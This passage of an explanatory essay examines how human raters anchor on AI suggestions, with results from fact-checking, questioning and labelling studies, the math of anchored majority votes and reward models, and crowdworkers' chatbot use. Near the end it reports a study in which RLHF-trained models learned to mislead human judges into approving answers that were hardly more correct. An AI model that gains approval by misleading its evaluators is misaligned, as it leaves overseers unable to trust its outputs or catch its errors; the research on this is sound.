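If a person already knows the answers to 30 percent of the questions (k) and the model gets 80 percent of those right (b), the person adds six percentage points of accuracy without catching any mistakes through questioning. If a newer model gets 99 percent of those familiar questions right, the person adds only 0.3 points.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found some support for the less interesting explanation. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who questioned the model for longer did worse, which one would not expect if questioning was the source of their success.

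However, hard questions probably lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, so these figures don't show that questioning was useless. On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for people's success on that test. Reading a long story may draw on abilities that people had and the model of the time lacked. The reanalysis still gives good reason to doubt that Bowman's participants were skilled at evaluating the model.

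### When the person knows less than the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge could hardly help. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first gave their answer as a probability, then talked to an OpenAI model for as long as they liked and answered again. The paper calls the model GPT-4 in some places and GPT-3.5 in others, and both are now obsolete.

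When asked directly, the model correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions. The researchers told people that the model was usually but not always right, and taught them ways to cross-examine it, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

People were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent afterwards. The model alone scored 75 percent, so people would have done better by copying its answers. Their judgment still had some value, because they moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

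People whose judgment is better than chance can still lower the overall score. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people got 72 of these right. But the overall score implies that they also got about 100 of the 576 cases that the model had answered correctly wrong. A rater who rejects answers from a fairly accurate model has to be very selective, because most of the answers are correct.

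In 20 of the 72 successes, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so these were not due to clever questioning. In 40, people drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this method will keep working, since a better model could be wrong without contradicting itself.

Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each possible answer. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, these participants were more accurate than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong. Overall, they scored 73 percent and the others scored 69 percent, but the planned test found no significant difference in how much the two groups had improved.

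The arguments made people less willing to follow the model in general. This worsened their Brier scores, which measure how far their stated probabilities were from the truth. People who hadn't seen both arguments scored slightly better, largely because they had more confidence in a model that was usually right. A developer who judged assistants by Brier score would prefer the one that encouraged deference.

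The choice of comparison matters for the same reason. Many experiments on debate, where two AIs argue for opposite answers, compare it with a single AI that has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts that AI scores 50 percent, so this baseline is easy to beat. A deployed model normally gives the answer it rates as best, so a judge who always trusts it is as accurate as the model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten human judges who saw only a modern frontier model's answer and argument.

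### Twenty minutes of research

The people in that experiment couldn't look anything up and spent about seven minutes on each question. Raters in a second experiment had a much better chance of judging answers correctly. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions from the same fields. The freelancers weren't professional researchers, and few had worked in medicine or law.

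For every question, the freelancers gave one probability before reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, another after reading them, and a final one after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into.

The freelancers scored 74 percent without the list and 73 percent with it. They each spent about 16 hours on research and ended up no more accurate than the answer they had read at the start. The list may have failed because it was poor. Experts thought only about 40 percent of its questions would help a non-expert. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers offered $15 for each right answer.

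The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they stood to earn the bonus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. For example, one question asked for the Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and GPT-4's answer explained the meaning of several words. A person can look up each word and confirm the explanation. If four of a wrong answer's five claims are true, someone who checks them one by one will mostly find support and may stop before reaching the false one.

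The researchers call this confirmation bias, but some of the increase in confidence could be reasonable. If the easiest pages to find seem to support the wrong answer, a careful person without AI might also become more confident in it. To separate bias from a reasonable response to the evidence, the researchers would need to know how confidence changed in people who researched the same questions without seeing an answer.

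They recruited ten such people. Without any AI answer, this group also averaged 73 percent, but its members' scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four points for people who had seen GPT-4's answer and no list. Two of the ten scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers in the main experiment, and two others scored 50 and 58 percent.

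The study had ten participants and did not assign them at random, so it can't establish that anchoring caused this pattern, but anchoring would produce it. Anyone who copies all of GPT-4's answers scores 75 percent, so the more people rely on those answers, the closer together their scores will be. That raises the scores of weak researchers and lowers those of strong ones. The average hides the drop among strong researchers, whose answers a developer would most want when looking for the model's mistakes.

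### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

These results fit a broader pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. When the AI was better than people, people working with it usually did worse than the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone. This suggests giving people only the cases where they are likely to be better than the AI.

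Jain and colleagues did this with their 1,918 Gemini sentences. They trained an AI fact-checker that works in five steps:

1. It splits a sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects quotations, and a program confirms that they match the search results word for word.
4. It explains what the evidence implies for each claim.
5. It gives a verdict of accurate or inaccurate.

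The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results, which left about 33 runs per sentence. The most common verdict became the fact-checker's final answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence. If 30 of 33 runs reached the same verdict, confidence was 91 percent. The method depends on confidence tracking accuracy, which it did fairly well.

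The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters recruited online. The correct labels came from specially trained raters.

| Sentences | Number | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7 percent | 80.6 percent |
| AI confidence of 62 percent or less | 280 | 60.5 percent | 71.3 percent |

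Individual raters averaged 75.1 percent on the full set. (An appendix to the paper gives the majority figure for the full set as 84.7 percent, which is still below the AI's.) People found the doubtful sentences harder too, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. The gain from sending these sentences to people follows directly from the table:

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

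This is a gain of 1.6 points (280/1,918 × 10.8), which raises accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. The researchers picked the 62 percent threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones. A range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on using exactly 62 percent.

A more serious weakness is that people never see the errors the AI makes when it is confident. Judging from the figures, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people checked. So more than half of its errors went into the final labels unchecked. Having the same raters label the sentences the AI was confident about would not have raised accuracy, because the AI did better than they did on those sentences on average. But people who see only the doubtful cases can't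 show a developer where a model is confidently wrong.

Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when the raters also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, a rise of 13 points. The evidence can't explain all of this improvement, because the researchers let previous participants join that round, so many raters were more practised than those in the unassisted round.

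### Nine ways to show the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues tested the evidence more fairly in a separate experiment, dividing raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different version of the AI's work. The table shows how the main versions affected accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from unassisted raters could easily have been due to chance.

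| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | Slightly worse, but possibly chance |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Much better | Much worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Much better | Much worse |
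| Two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount, from 67.3 to 73.3 percent for individual raters. When the AI's reasoning and verdict were added, accuracy was 69.8 percent, because raters did worse when the verdict was wrong, which cancelled most of the improvement when it was right.

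Raters who saw a wrong verdict with its confidence figure did worse than unassisted raters, even though the figure was 62 percent or lower for all of these sentences and came with a label such as "low". They also saw several warnings that the AI could be misleading. Putting a number beside a verdict may make it look more carefully considered.

Paying for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance either. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with a bonus equal to raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent right. On the sentences that the AI had misjudged, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. This limits how far one can generalise from the maze experiments, where higher pay made people less likely to accept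 wrong suggestions.

### Why evidence misleads people less

A rater who accepts an AI assistant's verdict on an answer no longer has to weigh anything, so the AI's mistake becomes the rater's. If the assistant shows quotations instead, the rater still has to judge the answer. The quotations can also be correct even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. For example, the AI might find a page that lists all ten Danube countries but miscount them.

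Jain and colleagues consider this a likely reason the quotations did no harm when the verdict was wrong. They sorted sentences only by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was good. If the AI's search had turned up a false source, the quotations might have misled people too.

The order of events in Recchia's second experiment fits the same account. The freelancers had access to far more evidence than these raters, but they read GPT-4's conclusion before looking for any, so they used the evidence to check that conclusion when it might have helped them form their own. The two studies differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

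A verdict without an explanation did less damage than a verdict with reasons, which doesn't fit the account perfectly. If the damage comes from replacing the rater's own judgment, a bare verdict should do the most. Perhaps people find a bare verdict easier to dismiss. If so, the harm comes from giving people a conclusion along with reasons to accept it.

Search results alone made no difference, although they should also have informed raters' judgment and raters spent longer on that version than on any other. The AI apparently helped by selecting a few relevant passages. That selection is also a form of influence, because an AI that quoted only one side could mislead people with accurate quotations. The AI in this experiment was trained to look for evidence both for and against each claim.

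The statistical support for showing quoted evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. The researchers compared nine versions with the unassisted group, so there was a considerable chance that at least one would look significant by luck, and the p-value for the evidence version was 0.023. That version did significantly better than the ones showing a verdict with confidence or two opposing fact-checks, but not significantly better than the one showing reasoning and a verdict. The finding that reasons and verdicts cause over-reliance has much stronger support (p < 0.001) than the finding that quotations improve accuracy.

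Opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt Jain's raters, whereas in Recchia's first experiment they helped people when the model was wrong. Many of Jain's raters may have ignored the two full fact-checks, because they contained twice as much text as any other version and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for a side. Neither experiment is a fair test of debate between AIs that are good at debating.

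Fact-checking also suits this kind of help unusually well, because a short quotation is often enough to show whether a sentence is accurate. A failed test might play the same role for code. It is less clear what an assistant should show someone judging which of two essays is better, since almost any passage it picks out will imply an opinion.

### When raters get better

The benefit of evidence did not last. In a later round, Jain and colleagues recruited from the same group of raters, many of whom now had practice with this task or similar ones. Without help, individual raters scored 82.7 percent on the full set, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. Better raters may have been more likely to return, which would account for some of the increase.

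On the 280 doubtful sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference. The version with reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the human majority vote gave these results:

| Help for raters in the later round | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3 percent |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5 percent |
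| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3 percent |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9 percent |

Practised raters without help came within one percentage point of the 91.3 percent that the earlier group reached with evidence. This suggests that much of the earlier improvement came from practice. An experienced rater may already know how to find the passages the assistant would have quoted, so the assistant would save some searching but add no information.

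The raters in the later round were still more accurate than the AI on the sentences it marked as uncertain, so sending those sentences to people remained useful after the AI's assistance stopped helping them. How long this remains useful also depends on the AI. The sentences came from Gemini answers of late 2023 and early 2024, and the fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. If a newer fact-checker marks only 3 percent of sentences as uncertain and people are still 10 points more accurate on those, sending them to people will add 0.3 points to overall accuracy.

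## What anchored labels do to reward models and test scores

When several raters label an item, developers often keep the majority's answer, but a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the raters copied from the same suggestion. So anchoring can make each rater more accurate and still leave the final labels much less useful for finding an AI's errors.

### A simple calculation

The size of the effect depends on three quantities:

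- h, the chance that a rater is right when working blind;
- m, the chance that the AI's suggestion is right;
- a, the adoption rate, or the chance that a rater who would have disagreed with the AI gives its answer after seeing it.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the raters and the AI make their mistakes independently. Then:

chance that a rater is right when the AI is right = h + (1 − h) × a

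chance that a rater is right when the AI is wrong = h × (1 − a)

In effect, the label is a copy of the AI's with probability a and the rater's own with probability 1 − a. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human-labelled and AI-labelled preferences as separate sources and defines bias as any difference between the AI's preferences and people's. An anchored dataset mixes the two sources but is presented as human data, and nobody can tell which labels are copies.

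The table shows calculated results, not measurements, for different adoption rates. It uses h = 0.75 and m = 0.88, which are close to the accuracy of Jain's raters and fact-checker. The AI's true accuracy is 88 percent in every row.

| Adoption rate | One rater is right | Majority of five is right | AI errors the majority catches | AI's score against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 75.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 80.1% |
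| 20% | 77.6% | 91.1% | 68.3% | 86.7% |
| 40% | 80.2% | 90.5% | 40.7% | 92.8% |
| 60% | 82.8% | 89.2% | 16.3% | 97.3% |
| 80% | 85.4% | 88.2% | 2.7% | 99.6% |

At an adoption rate of 80 percent, a single rater is ten points more accurate than a blind one, but a majority vote of such raters is slightly less accurate than a blind majority and catches almost none of the AI's errors.

In a set of 1,000 sentences, the AI gets 120 wrong. A blind majority catches about 108 of these but mislabels 91 sentences that the AI got right. An anchored majority catches three and mislabels one. The totals are similar, with 104 wrong labels from the blind raters and 118 from the anchored ones. But nearly all of the anchored raters' wrong labels repeat the AI's mistakes.

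The majority vote is most accurate when raters adopt a few of the AI's suggestions, because a fairly good AI then adds information without overwhelming the vote. That might suit a developer who wants only correct labels, but the labels become less useful for finding the AI's errors with each row down the table.

### How realistic are these numbers?

An adoption rate of 80 percent is pessimistic, since the students who reviewed parser output had rates between 32 and 49 percent. If we replace the single rate a with the rates from the datasets of Berger and colleagues (34 percent for right suggestions and 20 percent for wrong ones), the majority of five is right 93.2 percent of the time. That is better than both the blind majority and the AI, but it still catches only 68 percent of the AI's errors. Raters who see a pre-filled label before forming a view may adopt suggestions more often than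 this, but the worst row of the table shows what could happen rather than typical labelling.

The assumption that raters make independent mistakes is also wrong, because some questions are hard for everyone. Correcting it lowers the estimated accuracy of a majority vote among blind raters. Suppose each rater is right 90 percent of the time on 70 percent of the questions but only 40 percent of the time on the rest. Their average is still 75 percent, but a majority vote of five blind raters is now right on only 78.9 percent of questions, because voting lowers accuracy on the hard questions. That is closer than the table's 89.6 percent to the result in Jain's first round, where a majority vote raised accuracy only from 75.1 to 80.6 percent.

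If the AI is equally accurate on both kinds of question and the adoption rate is 80 percent, the anchored majority is right 88.0 percent of the time, nine percentage points more than the blind majority. But it catches only 3 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 79 percent for the blind majority. Shared mistakes among raters can thus reverse which majority is more accurate, while the blind majority still catches more of the AI's errors.

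People may also make the same mistakes as the AI. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where a person and the AI had disagreed, and at how a second person would answer without seeing the AI's answer. The second person agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time when it was wrong. If each of five blind raters had a 47 percent chance of being right on such items, their majority would catch 44 percent of the errors, half as many as in the table. Blind labels therefore don't guarantee that a developer will find an AI's mistakes, but anchored raters have the same weakness and also adopt some of the AI's wrong answers.

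In simulations based on real choices, *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) found that groups of people with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. The advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike, so the groups lost knowledge that the AI did not have. The AI of 2021 is long out of date, and a group's loss should shrink as AI improves relative to its members. How much people's mistakes differ from one another's and from the AI's matters as much as how often they adopt its suggestions.

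### Who gains when raters write the answer key

Errors in the answer key make test scores inaccurate. In the first table, an AI that is really 88 percent accurate scores 80.1 percent against blind labels and 99.6 percent against labels anchored on its own suggestions. Real experiments have also found that anchored labels inflate scores, both for parsers and for GPT-4's conversation themes.

The blind score is too low by eight points, but this error distorts comparisons between models less, because blind raters' random mistakes lower every model's score while anchoring raises only the AI's. Suppose a rival model is 95 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the AI's and the raters'. Against blind labels, the rival scores 85.7 percent and beats the AI. Against anchored labels, it scores 84.4 percent and loses by 15 points, mainly because the answer key marks it wrong wherever it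 corrects the AI.

Using a different company's model to make the suggestions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the next table, the model under development is 88 percent accurate. Raters see suggestions from different sources, each also 88 percent accurate, and adopt 80 percent of the suggestions.

| Source of the suggestions | Errors of the model that the labels correct | Model's score against the labels |
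|---|---|---|
| None (blind labels) | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Another AI with unrelated errors | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| Another AI that shares half of the model's errors | 51.3% | 87.9% |
| The model itself | 2.7% | 99.6% |

When raters anchor on an AI whose errors are unrelated to the model's, their labels correct the model about as well as blind labels do. But the model also learns the other AI's mistakes, which account for most of the 12 percent of labels that are wrong. When the two systems share half of their errors, the labels correct only about half of the model's mistakes. The score of 87.9 percent is almost exactly right only because the errors labeled as correct happen to offset the good answers labeled as wrong.

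Models trained on similar text, or on each other's output, are likely to share some errors. Developers can easily overlook this when the models come from different companies and so look independent. In the earlier experiment, each of the two parsers scored higher on labels anchored on the other's output than on human labels.

### What a model learns from its own labels

Suppose a developer has a model label 10,000 training examples, and the model gets 1,200 of them wrong. The developer shows the labels to raters with an 80 percent adoption rate, pays for 50,000 human judgments, and trains the model on the majority answer for each example. The final labels differ from the model's on only about 42 examples, correcting 32 of its errors and introducing 10 new ones.

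Blind raters would contradict the model 1,987 times and be wrong in 911 of those cases. Many of those errors would be scattered, and scattered errors do less harm in training than repeated ones. The 1,168 errors that anchored raters leave in place are the model's own, so training on them reinforces whatever pattern produced them.

Labels that copy a model can still be useful. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes two reward models. One learned from 5,000 comparisons labelled by a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, with no human labels, and the other learned from human labels of the quality that the developer uses in its products. The researchers trained a chat assistant with each, and the two assistants did equally well on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers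 suspect the human labels were better.

This suggests that a model often contains knowledge it doesn't yet use well, and that training on its own labels can help it use that knowledge better. The experiment compared AI labels with human ones and did not test labels people gave after seeing a suggestion. But it weakens the case for assisted labels as much as the case for blind ones, because the developer can use the model's labels without paying raters to approve them if they are good enough, and otherwise needs raters who will disagree with them.

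### How preference labels can flip

A reward model's formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), is known as the Bradley-Terry model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the scores r to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. If a share p of raters prefers A, the scores that fit that pair best are the ones that satisfy:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

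Suppose answer A correctly says that the Danube flows through ten countries, while answer B says nine but is better written. An AI judge prefers B. Without seeing its verdict, 75 percent of raters prefer A, so a reward model should score A higher than B by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10. If raters see the verdict first, and a fraction a of those who would have preferred A switch to B, the share who prefer A falls to 0.75 × (1 − a).

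| Adoption rate | Raters who prefer the right answer | Right answer's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | +1.10 |
| 20% | 60% | +0.41 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| 80% | 15% | −1.73 |

Once the adoption rate passes one third, most labels favour the wrong answer, and the reward model learns to prefer it. More labels then make the reward model more certain of the wrong answer. The general threshold is:

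a = 1 − 1 / (2h)

If 60 percent of blind raters would get a comparison right, the majority label becomes wrong once more than 17 percent of raters copy a wrong answer from the AI. If every blind rater would get it right, the threshold is 50 percent, and above that rate the label is wrong however skilled the other raters are. Hard comparisons therefore flip first, and the risk is greatest where many raters would have chosen the AI's wrong answer anyway.

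The 20 percent adoption rate for wrong advice in Berger's datasets would not flip the Danube comparison, but it would remove more than half of the right answer's lead. The rates for the students who reviewed parsers fall on both sides of the threshold, but they combine right and wrong suggestions and come from a grammar task. Nobody seems to have published the adoption rate for wrong suggestions in a large preference dataset, so the number of real comparisons that flip is unknown.

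### From a small shift to a changed model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, provide a way to trace such a shift through training. They hypothesize, but have not tested, that distressing work changes which answers raters reward, for instance by making immediate emotional validation more appealing. Their algebra applies to any systematic shift in preferences, including one caused by anchoring.

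They start with a dataset in which only some of the labels are affected:

observed preference = original preference + f × δ

Here f is the share of labels that raters gave under the affected conditions, and δ is how far those conditions moved the preference. In the Danube example with an adoption rate of 80 percent, δ is −0.60. If half of the raters saw the AI's verdict, the share who prefer the right answer falls from 75 to 45 percent, so the label still flips. It would stay correct only if fewer than about 42 percent of the raters saw the verdict.

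The next step is reinforcement learning, which makes answers with higher rewards more common. In the ideal case, a change of Δr in the gap between two answers' rewards multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by:

exp(Δr / λ)

λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a preference that moves from 50 to 53 percent, which changes the reward gap by only 0.12. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, that small change more than triples the odds of the favoured answer. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, and one shifted comparison would hardly matter among thousands. A shift that always favours the same kind of answer could matter a great deal.

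The usual check on a reward model would probably miss this bias. Developers hold back some preference labels and measure how often the reward model predicts them. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, held-back labels from the same affected raters contain the same bias, so a reward model that had learned to imitate the AI judge would score well on them.

They propose looking for traces in the labels and in the finished model. In the labels, an auditor would look for preferences that drift as raters work, or jump when the developer changes the instructions or model version. In the model, the auditor would compare answers to 200 prompts in four groups, from grief and loneliness to neutral questions, to see whether emotional validation rises only where the hypothesis predicts it.

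A developer could adapt the first check to anchoring fairly easily. If the developer replaces the suggesting AI and raters' preferences on similar prompts immediately move toward the new AI's verdicts, anchoring is a likely cause. The timing alone would not prove it, because new instructions or new raters often arrive with a new system. For the second check, an auditor would need to know some harmless tendency of the suggesting AI, such as writing long lists, and test whether the trained model had acquired it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a model acting as judge can pass on such traits with no human rater involved.

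### The missing experiment

To test how anchored labels affect reward models, researchers could have two comparable groups of raters judge the same pairs of answers, showing an AI's verdict to only one group. They could then train a reward model on each group's labels and compare the two models on questions with known answers. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

The closest study, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), taught 124 people the scoring rules of a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. They then saw pairs of short routes and chose the one in each pair that showed better behaviour. One group saw how many points each route had earned. Another saw each route's "regret", which measures how far it fell short of the best possible play. A third saw only the routes. Nobody told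 the participants to use the numbers.

People's choices moved toward whichever number they saw. The researchers trained reward functions on the choices and had a program find the best way to play under each one. Reward functions trained on choices from the groups that saw numbers led to near-optimal play more often than those from the group that saw none, except in one comparison at the largest dataset size, where the results were equal.

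A number on a rater's screen can therefore change the rater's preferences, the reward function learned from them and the resulting behaviour. The changes in this experiment were mostly improvements, because the researchers had calculated the numbers from the true scoring rules. Wrong numbers would presumably affect all three too, but the experiment didn't include any.

A follow-up by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did collect choices on the same pairs of routes in every group. This time, the researchers trained some people to judge by points earned and others by regret. Each trained group's choices fitted its intended rule better than untrained people's choices did. Reward functions learned from the regret group's choices did well, but those learned from the points group's choices did comparatively poorly. More consistent labels did not always produce a better reward function, which is a reason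 to be cautious about the consistency that suggestions create.

### When each model helps to train the next

Labels from one training round help produce the model that makes suggestions in the next. Beck and colleagues call this a recursive cycle and warn that errors raters accept could become embedded in later models and grow.

The simple calculation predicts that heavy anchoring makes progress very slow but doesn't make the model worse. It assumes that each new model is exactly as accurate as the labels it learned from, and that its errors fall on new examples at random. A model that starts at 88 percent accuracy reaches only 89.0 percent after five rounds with an adoption rate of 80 percent, and 93.5 percent with a rate of 40 percent.

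Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found two places where errors were amplified. One was when a neural network learned from people's answers. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The network trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time.

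The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with the same three-point bias, it reproduced the bias exactly. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time. When the faces don't help predict the label, a network makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common one.

Blind labels are noisier than anchored ones, and if blind raters share a slight bias, training may enlarge it, which complicates the argument for using them. Anchored raters would give the network more consistent labels, but those labels would carry the bias of the AI that suggested them.

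Glickman and Sharot then had new people do the task with the biased network. Each person answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. People changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the network, compared with 11 percent of disagreements with another person. Their beliefs about the source mattered more than the actual source. People changed their answer 32 percent of the time when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, and 17 percent when they presented the network's answers as a person's.

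More worryingly, people became more likely to answer "more sad" even before they saw the network's answer for each face. The share of these answers rose from 49.9 percent at the start to an average of 56.3 percent while they worked with the network, and to 61.4 percent in the last block. These answers would count as blind labels, yet the network's earlier suggestions had changed how people judged. Asking raters to answer first prevents them from copying a suggestion but may not prevent this kind of learning.

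Learning from an algorithm could also make people more accurate. In a task with moving dots, an algorithm that was always right reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points on a 100-point scale. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, and they underestimated its influence. These were quick perceptual judgments, and professional raters with written guidelines may be influenced less. The main experiment also ran the feedback loop only once, without training a second network on the answers of the people who had worked with the first.

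Training could also make suggestions more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that people approved a model's answers more often after RLHF, by 6.0 and 9.4 points in two versions of a reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, though the answers were hardly more correct. If that happens between rounds, the adoption rate rises and later raters catch fewer errors. In the first table, a rise in adoption from 40 to 80 percent cuts the share of AI errors that the majority catches from 41 percent to 3 percent.

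The evidence for this is weaker than it first looked. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, from ICLR Blogposts, reports serious faults in the training setup. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the story the questions were about. The model being trained saw only a short extract, which in 86 to 88 percent of examples did not contain enough information to settle the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could mainly learn to make its answers sound convincing.

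When the critics repeated one version of the reading task with the full stories, a newer base model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval can reward misleading answers. They did not repeat the part of the study with human judges, so it is unknown whether people would still approve more wrong answers from the corrected model.

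## How much independent human judgment is left, and how much training needs

Even if a developer shows raters no AI suggestions, their labels may not be independent of AI, because raters can ask a chatbot on their own. Many crowdworkers earn a fixed amount per task, so a tool that finishes a task in seconds raises their hourly pay.

### Crowdworkers who use chatbots unasked

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made one of the first estimates of how often crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to condense a medical paper's abstract into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and on 320 written by ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new summaries from the workers. It classified 21 of them (46 percent)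 as more likely than not to be machine-written, or 15 (33 percent) with a much stricter threshold.

The researchers also logged keystrokes. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. That suggests it rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing, though five summaries are weak evidence. The whole sample was also small, so even the lower estimate could be anywhere between 20 and 45 percent. The task was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these figures were probably higher than for most crowd work at the time.

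A larger follow-up a few weeks later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated language model use at about a third on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. The team then split 720 workers into groups to test ways of discouraging it. Asking workers directly not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy it, cut estimated use from 28 to 16 percent. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used one was not a reliable check. Of 31 people who met the strictest criteria for use, such as pasting text that included pieces of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

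The machine-written summaries kept 40 percent of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31 percent for human summaries. But they were much more alike, scoring 46 on a measure of uniformity, compared with 27 for human summaries. Anchored labels can likewise be of decent quality but much more alike than labels people produce independently.

Those studies are now three years old. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, repeated the exercise in the summer of 2025 with a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They estimated from pasted text and other signs that fewer than 10 percent of respondents on Prolific had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk.

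Each of those groups had only about 50 people, and nobody knows for certain which answers came from a machine. Still, chance can't explain a gap that large. Giving an opinion about drones takes much less effort than summarising a medical paper, so these results don't show that Prolific's workers have become more honest since 2023. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no AI use, but the first group had at most four users, so the drop to zero could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

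Researchers who buy crowd work often don't know how much of it is machine-written. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported noticing answers from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 percent did, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed such answers. The most common clue was a writing style that seemed like AI.

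All of this evidence concerns written text. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on one leaves no writing style or pasted text to detect. How often that happens is unknown, but the adoption model from the previous section can be used to calculate its effect. Suppose five raters each have a 75 percent chance of spotting a model's error alone. If each also has a one-in-three chance of asking that model and copying its verdict, a majority vote catches 50 percent of its errors, compared with 90 percent if nobody asks. Because the developer showed the raters no suggestion, it would probably record their labels as blind.

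### Contractors who train chatbots

AI companies now get much of their feedback from contractors with relevant expertise, who earn more than crowdworkers and work under stricter rules. Some of these contractors use chatbots too. In September, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs for doing so, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

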